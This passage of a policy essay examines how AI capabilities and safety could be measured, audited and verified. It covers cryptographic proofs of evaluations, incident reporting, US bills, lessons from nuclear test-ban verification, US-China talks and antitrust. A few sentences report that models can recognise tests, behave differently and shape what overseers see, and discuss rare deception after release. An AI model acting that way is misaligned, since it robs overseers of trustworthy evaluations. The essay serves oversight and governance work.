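Results from different companies also have to be comparable. Ho and colleagues note that scores often depend on the wording of the prompt, the software around the model and how much compute it may use for each answer. If two companies choose these for themselves, the one that tries less hard to bring out dangerous skills will appear to have the safer model. A regulator therefore has to specify these conditions as well as the questions. A combined score like Ho and colleagues' makes comparison easier, but a regulator worried about pathogens would still need a test about pathogens, because the combined score hides differences between skills. Claude models, for instance, did better at programming than their overall scores predicted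 and worse on a test that uses images.

The hardest requirement to meet is that nobody can game the test. A developer can train its model on questions from the test, much as Volkswagen tuned its cars to pass laboratory emissions tests. Auditors can counter this by writing new questions and keeping them secret. Secret questions do less to stop a model from behaving differently when it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models can increasingly shape what their overseers see.

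Most benchmarks also become too easy within months or years, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research in particular are getting harder to measure. A law that named one test would soon be as out of date as one that named a number of operations. A better law would describe the danger, such as helping a novice make a weapon, and let an agency replace the test when it becomes outdated.

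### Auditing a model without its weights

An auditor can run most tests without receiving the model. The company keeps the weights on its own servers, and the auditor sends questions over the internet and records the answers. To find out what a model could do if someone misused it, the auditor also needs a version without the filters that block dangerous requests. Some abilities show up only after more training. To test for these, the auditor can supply training examples, have the company's servers retrain a copy, and test it without seeing the weights.

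Unless the test runs inside a secure enclave, this arrangement lets the company see the questions, so the auditor can use them only once. The auditor must also trust that the answers came from the right model. A cryptographic proof can address this by tying the published score to a particular set of weights.

1. The company publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. The auditor commits to the questions and the marking program, so that nobody can change them after seeing the results.
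3. The company runs the model and proves that the committed weights produced each answer.
4. The auditor checks the proofs, marks the answers, and publishes the score next to the fingerprint of the weights, so that customers can match it to the proofs they receive.

Proving a thousand answers is already practical for a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick. At 500 tokens each, the answers total half a million tokens, which one H100 could prove in about 76 minutes at FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens a second. If the model reasoned for 50,000 tokens before each answer, the proofs would take one H100 more than five days, or 100 H100s a little over an hour.

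The proof covers only what the company has committed to, and it doesn't improve a bad test. Instructions that the company adds to every conversation can greatly change a model's behaviour, so the commitment should include them. Each update to the weights changes the fingerprint, so a regulator would have to decide which updates need a new test. If they all did, a company that retrains its model every week would never finish testing.

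Auditors need more than prompts to answer some questions. To find out how much AI is speeding up a company's research, they have to look at its internal records and talk to its staff. METR did this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The contract let METR disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. This is better than a verdict alone, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. Amodei has promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic, and they are also meant to check measurements like the company's 26% figure.

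### What a model does after its release

Tests before release will miss rare failures. If a model deceives nobody in 3,000 trials, its true rate of deception could still be as high as one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model that carried out a million tasks a day would deceive people about 1,000 times a day.

Incident reports are the simplest way to learn about such failures. Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. These incidents include certain deadly harms, losing control of a model, and a model using deceptive techniques outside a test. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to gather evidence while AI changes too fast to write detailed rules with confidence. Companies design and disclose their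 own safety practices, and officials check the claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The report says that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and decide how to sort the urgent reports from the rest.

The number of incidents a company reports can be misleading, because it depends on how hard the company looks for them. Suppose one company has 20 incidents, looks hard for them and reports 16, while another has 60, barely looks and reports 6. The second company seems safer, but it has three times as many incidents. A regulator who punishes companies for the number of incidents they report will teach them to stop looking. It would make more sense to punish a company for failing to report an incident it should have reported, which somebody else may discover.

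Regulators can learn more from usage records. The company that runs a model can log what people ask and how the model responds, and an investigator can consult the log after an attack. Nobody has to keep such a log when people run open-weight models on their own machines. Logs may also include medical questions, business plans and confessions. Automatic filters reduce the amount people have to read, but people still have to read some of it. If one request in a million is dangerous, a filter that wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand will flag a thousand innocent people's conversations for each dangerous one, and somebody may read them all to find it.

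For many purposes, a regulator could make do with totals, such as how many accounts the company closed because their users tried to make weapons. The company could delete ordinary logs after a few weeks and require a court order before showing a particular person's logs to anyone outside. Totals are hard to check, though, so an auditor might need to read a small random sample of the logs.

AI agents raise a different problem, because they act on other people's systems. If an agent starts guessing passwords on a hospital's website, the hospital may not know whose agent it is. An agent identifier would be a label, somewhat like a car's number plate, that the agent presents when it connects. It would name the company responsible for the agent, the model it runs on, and where to report trouble. A digital signature would make the label hard to forge. The hospital could then notify the operator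 and block that agent without blocking all others.

Criminals won't label their agents, so websites would have to restrict agents without identifiers. They would then need to tell unlabelled agents from human visitors, and people might have to prove that they are human. A permanent identifier could also reduce privacy. If someone's agent showed the same number to a clinic, a bank and an employer, the three could combine their records. The agent could use a different number for each site, with a registry that linked the numbers only under a court order, but hackers would have good reason to attack that registry.

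### What the American bills would require

State laws so far mostly require developers to disclose information, although California published its next steps towards mandatory standards in November 2026 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on advanced AI that were before Congress at the start of December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ a lot in how much a regulator would have to measure.

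| Bill | Who tests the models | What the bill adds | What the regulator would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Whether a model is dangerous enough to block |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before each advanced model's release | Whether every advanced model is safe enough to release |
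| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, possible limits on growth in capabilities, and liability for unintended harm to third parties | The same for models in internal use, plus how fast capabilities are growing and how closely people oversee AI research |

A licensing system like MONITOR's depends most on good tests, because the regulator has to decide whether to approve every advanced model. If evaluators can't tell whether a model is safe, the regulator has to approve or delay it without evidence. FRONTIER's regulator could use its power only in clear cases, but it might then miss the unclear ones.

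The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the most demanding proposal. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set and keep to limits on either how fast capabilities grow or the inputs to development. The choice matters because a sudden acceleration in capabilities is hard to detect reliably from test scores. When Ho and colleagues simulated one, their method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating an alarm only as a reason to investigate further. An official who used the method to enforce a limit on capability growth would often accuse companies that had done nothing wrong.

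Compute is an input, and officials could measure it much more precisely, although better algorithms would weaken a limit on it over time. They could also cap compute and use test scores to decide when to lower the cap. The bill's requirement for "meaningful human oversight" is harder to quantify. Anthropic's estimate of how much research is led by AI is a start, but it doesn't show how carefully people check the work.

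The liability rule needs less measurement in advance, because a court would assess harm that had already happened. The victim would still have to show whose model caused the harm, and agent identifiers and usage records would help them do so.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about fifteenfold in that time, so any number Congress wrote into the bill now would be badly out of date before it applied. Outside audits may start much sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

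## Do verification tools make agreements more likely?

No one can order the United States or China to accept inspectors, as Congress can order American companies to accept auditors, so each country will let them in only if it wants the agreement they would be checking. Amodo, which builds verification equipment, writes that verification technologies "enabled extraordinary international coordination on nuclear development" and could do the same for AI. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* calls the difficulty of checking compliance the major obstacle to an international slowdown. But *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by Panda and James McKeon (2026), reviews the same nuclear history and concludes that the main obstacles to verification were political, both at home and abroad.

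### Seven inspections or three

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt each government could accept, not figures from seismologists.

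Research had already narrowed the gap. In 1959 the United States started Project Vela, a programme to find better ways of detecting nuclear tests underground, in the atmosphere and in space. It eventually supplied standard seismometers to about 120 stations in some 60 countries. Its early results suggested that fewer Soviet earthquakes could be mistaken for tests than American officials had thought, which helped the United States accept fewer than the 20 inspections it had wanted in 1961.

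Suppose that 60 tremors a year might be tests and one of them is. Inspecting 20 at random gives a one-in-three chance of visiting the right place. If better instruments cut the number of doubtful tremors to 21, seven inspections give the same chance, and if they cut it to nine, three are enough. In principle, seismologists could have closed the whole gap without either government accepting more risk.

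Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer of three inspections a year by July 1963. On 5 August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, which were the kind that required inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground.

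Techniques for detecting tests in the atmosphere existed well before the treaty. American aircraft had detected the first Soviet bomb in 1949 by collecting radioactive dust. The United States launched the first pair of Vela satellites, which were designed to detect tests in space, a week after the treaty took effect. No technique was good enough at detecting underground tests, which gave both sides a reason to refuse to ban them. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and American military leaders had other objections to a complete ban.

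Vela also showed how research on detection can raise new doubts. Physicists had calculated in 1959 that a bomb in a large underground cavity would shake the ground much less. In 1966, Vela researchers tested this in a Mississippi salt dome and found that the cavity made the signal about 70 times weaker. A government that wanted a reason to distrust seismometers could now cite that measurement.

### The 1988 experiment

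In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither ratified it for 16 years. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, but many seismologists disagreed.

They were arguing about rock. Seismologists estimate the power of an explosion, Y, from its seismic magnitude, m, with a formula like

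$$m = a + 0.75\log_{10} Y$$

where a depends on how well the local rock carries the waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, carries them better than the rock in Nevada. If an analyst uses a value of a that is too low by 0.3, the estimate of Y is too high by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal test of 100 kilotons then looks like an illegal one of 250.

In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada in August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan that September. One method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which it shortened indicated the explosion's power without assumptions about distant rock. Seismometers recorded the same explosions, so each side could check its formula for estimating power from seismic readings.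 The two countries signed new verification rules for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

In this case the agreement came first, its opponents cited verification as a reason not to ratify it, and the technique then removed their objection. But the experiment required favorable political conditions. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to it in December 1987, at the summit where they signed the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles. A year earlier, the Soviet government had let a private American group put seismometers near its test site, which would have been hard to imagine under Gorbachev's predecessors.

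*Verification for International AI Governance*, from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, credits new methods of verifying missiles with making the INF Treaty possible. The Soviet Union's new willingness to accept inspections also mattered. Once Soviet negotiators accepted very intrusive inspections, the United States dropped some of its own most intrusive demands, because it also had secrets to protect. A government risks little by demanding inspections that the other side will never accept, and the demand makes it look serious about an agreement.

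The best evidence for developing verification tools before negotiating is probably the 1972 US-Soviet freeze on the number of long-range missile launchers. Spy satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since 1960, and the negotiators limited launchers partly because satellites could count them.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the best counterexample to the idea that verification tools make agreements more likely. Its monitoring network has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, including the first, which was smaller than a kiloton. But the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, China hasn't ratified it either, and it still isn't in force 30 years after its adoption in 1996.

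Verification tools have affected what countries could ban and how easily opponents could block a deal. They have done much less to make governments want one. But the political opening in 1987 might not have lasted long enough for engineers to invent a verification method from scratch, which is another reason to build the tools early, as Steinhardt and Panda advise.

### How data centres differ from bombs

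Seismometers in other countries can detect a large underground explosion without the consent of whoever set it off, but a training run produces no comparable signal across a border. Although satellites may find the data centre, inspectors need equipment on the site or the owner's cooperation to learn what it is computing.

The quantities inspectors look for also change faster for AI than for nuclear weapons. For decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency has treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability may fall by a factor of six in one year. Software can change after inspectors leave, and models can be copied. The Oxford report describes software changes as a particular problem for weapons that contain AI, because an army could show inspectors a compliant drone and update it the next day.

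Panda and McKeon complain that people who borrow from nuclear history often confuse two kinds of verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme is really civilian. Arms control verification checks whether rival countries are keeping a deal with each other, with methods ranging from the INF Treaty's intrusive inspections to the test ban's remote sensors. A deal between the United States and China on AI would need some of both, because inspectors would look for forbidden work inside civilian businesses, as the IAEA does, but on behalf of a military rival.

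Software is easier to verify than nuclear warheads in one respect, because a cryptographic commitment can identify a model exactly without revealing anything about it. Nuclear inspectors have never had such a simple way to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning about its design, which is one reason most treaties counted missiles and launchers instead.

Daley is more worried about a strategic difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Some nuclear treaties worked because each country accepted that it could not escape the other's weapons. If the leader in AI expects to gain a permanent advantage, it has no similar reason to hold back. Daley therefore examines a more modest deal, in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let a joint body monitor it. Both could continue developing AI without being taken by surprise.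 Even this deal would appeal to the leading country only if that country doubted that a small lead would last.

Daley also argues that the usual problems of verification make one another worse in AI. Suppose inspectors record a data centre's power use to look for hidden training. Better AI tools for analysing the recordings will catch more cheating, but they may also reveal when the company starts work on its next product. If the company then supplies less detailed recordings, the inspectors become less certain, and domestic opponents of the deal demand more access. Sealed systems that report only "match" or "no match" would avoid much of this.

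### What the United States and China have discussed

AI was on the agenda when Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States did not issue a matching statement. It predicts that worries about intent, access, verification, security and relative advantage will make the talks fragile.

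Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September the US and China agreed to continue the talks and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. AI also came up during Xi's three-day visit to the White House that month, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). By November, Brookings was advertising a discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, about how the two governments were moving forward with the dialogue and an emergency channel.

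An emergency channel needs hardly any verification technology, because a country that receives a warning can decide whether to believe it. Such a channel may still be a useful first step. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, less than two months before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

Researchers from the United States and China have gone further than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, is by twelve researchers from the two countries and elsewhere. It draws on past cooperation between countries to explore what the two could verify together, starting by turning broad goals into specific, checkable claims. For example, "we test our models for dangerous abilities" is hard to verify, but "the model with this fingerprint took this test before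 its release, and scored below 20%" is much easier.

The paper then discusses three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. These seem to correspond to inspectors, cryptographic proofs and network taps, respectively. It also considers how the countries could develop verification mechanisms that both trust. Shih and colleagues caution that some of the mechanisms are much less mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will require more research and testing, and the involvement of officials and companies. None of the researchers can commit a government to anything, but a proposal written jointly by Chinese and American researchers is harder for either side to dismiss as a trick.

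Joint research may be easier to start than joint inspections. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggest that verification mechanisms are one of the more suitable subjects because cooperation on them carries less risk of leaking secrets or advancing dangerous capabilities. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites American and Soviet work on satellite monitoring, inspection techniques and exchanges of missile data. An AI version of the 1988 experiment might let engineers from each country attach agreed sensors to a small data centre in the other. The host would run a mixture of training and inference, without needing to use a valuable model, and both sides would compare the sensors' results with what the chips actually did.

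Some disagreements would remain even if the sensors worked perfectly. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University wants scientists in China, the United States and other countries to decide together which abilities to test and how to check them without exposing model weights or trade secrets. But in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong also calls it naive to think that verification can take the politics out of technology, since somebody has to choose the red lines and supply the test data.

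A third country could do some of the checking. The Lowy Institute argues that Australia would be a credible contributor because it has no leading AI company to favour and little use for a rival's secrets, but admits that China is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral. Australia might be more useful as a place to test the equipment, since it has about 160 data centres and decades of experience with nuclear monitoring.

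### How soon the tools could be ready

The Oxford report and RAND's *Verifying International Agreements on AI* both appeared in July 2025. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is a little older, with estimates from November 2024.

RAND sorts the options into six layers, each of which could in principle verify a whole agreement by itself. One relies on security features inside AI chips. Two use devices outside the chips, such as network taps and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

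| Report | Methods that rely on people | Devices outside the chip | New features inside the chip | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford) | Comparatively quick to set up | Perhaps only several months of focused work | Several years before enough new chips are in use | Rules on data-centre computing unverifiable in 2025, but verifiable after five years of serious effort |
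| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (RAND) | Some assurance with little preparation | Cheats could get around them without substantial further research | Severe security problems, and old chips may need replacing | No date |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* (MIRI) | Under a year for interviews and whistleblower programmes | One to two years to develop a secure add-on for location checks, plus a year to make and fit it | At least two years for secure location checks | Minimal versions in months, more robust ones in a few years |

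The estimates differ less than they seem. In all three reports' forecasts, the methods that rely on people are ready first and new chips last. The Oxford estimate of several months is for designing, building and installing a device, while its five-year estimate is for a working system that covers a whole country's data centres. That system would also need a neutral data centre for running tests on secret models and data, which both sides would build and guard together.

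Using several layers can make up for the weakness of each. If each of the three layers that rely on people had a 10% chance of catching a violation, and they worked independently, together they would have a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³). That would be just enough to deter cheating in the two-firm race. But the layers may fail together. For example, a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

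A violation is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. If 500 people know and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 92%. With 50 people, it falls to 22%. RAND's layers rely on AI projects having large workforces, and that assumption has weakened since 2025 as AI systems have taken over more of the work. A future project might need only a few dozen trusted people.

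The Oxford report deliberately made several worst-case assumptions, including that algorithms would improve quickly and that developers could train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. The assumption about algorithms now looks realistic, given how little compute Anthropic's recent models took to train. This strengthens the report's conclusions but weakens MIRI's example of an agreement based on a compute threshold.

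Some tools have arrived sooner than a cautious planner would have assumed in 2025. FlashProve can already generate proofs for a sample of a large model's answers. MIRI wrote that secure location checks were at least two years away, and about two years later Nvidia began requiring location checks from some foreign customers. But MIRI was considering a government that would spend billions of dollars to cheat, while Nvidia's software has only had to deal with smugglers. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 could also cause delays.

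The most important assumption is political will. MIRI's estimates assume it on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, "but globally". Oxford's estimate of five years assumes serious effort, but at the end of 2026 the most advanced projects were still pilots on a few racks of servers. If governments began a serious effort in 2027, Oxford's estimate would give a date of about 2032. MIRI warns that countries may not have a few years to spare if they start only after a catastrophe.

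Starting sooner has some public support. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The pollsters didn't ask whether respondents would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

### Antitrust law at home

Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal problem in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products could well violate it.

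On 18 September 2026, people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The customers will have to show that there was an agreement, and executives can say similar things in public without having made one. American courts also generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a new policy, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did.

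A private pact would be harder to defend, even if the companies' motives were good. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that banned its members from competing on price. The society said cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the Court replied, in effect, that only Congress could decide that competition was bad for safety.

Before the lawsuit, Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

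An exemption would give the companies more certainty, but they might abuse it. A few leading developers could call a limit on new models a safety measure and use it to keep prices high or hold back a smaller rival. Guidance is less risky, and it has worked for a related problem. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could normally share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. But such guidance mostly helps with sharing information, and few lawyers would rely on it to approve a joint delay.

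Less ambitious cooperation is easier to justify. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Such testing doesn't restrict what either company sells.

A law that set the limit would avoid most of the problem, because each company would be obeying the government and wouldn't need a promise from its competitors. Verification tools could also help. If companies report to an independent inspector who announces only which of them have complied, they can learn whether their rivals are keeping to the limit without exchanging release dates, prices or research plans.
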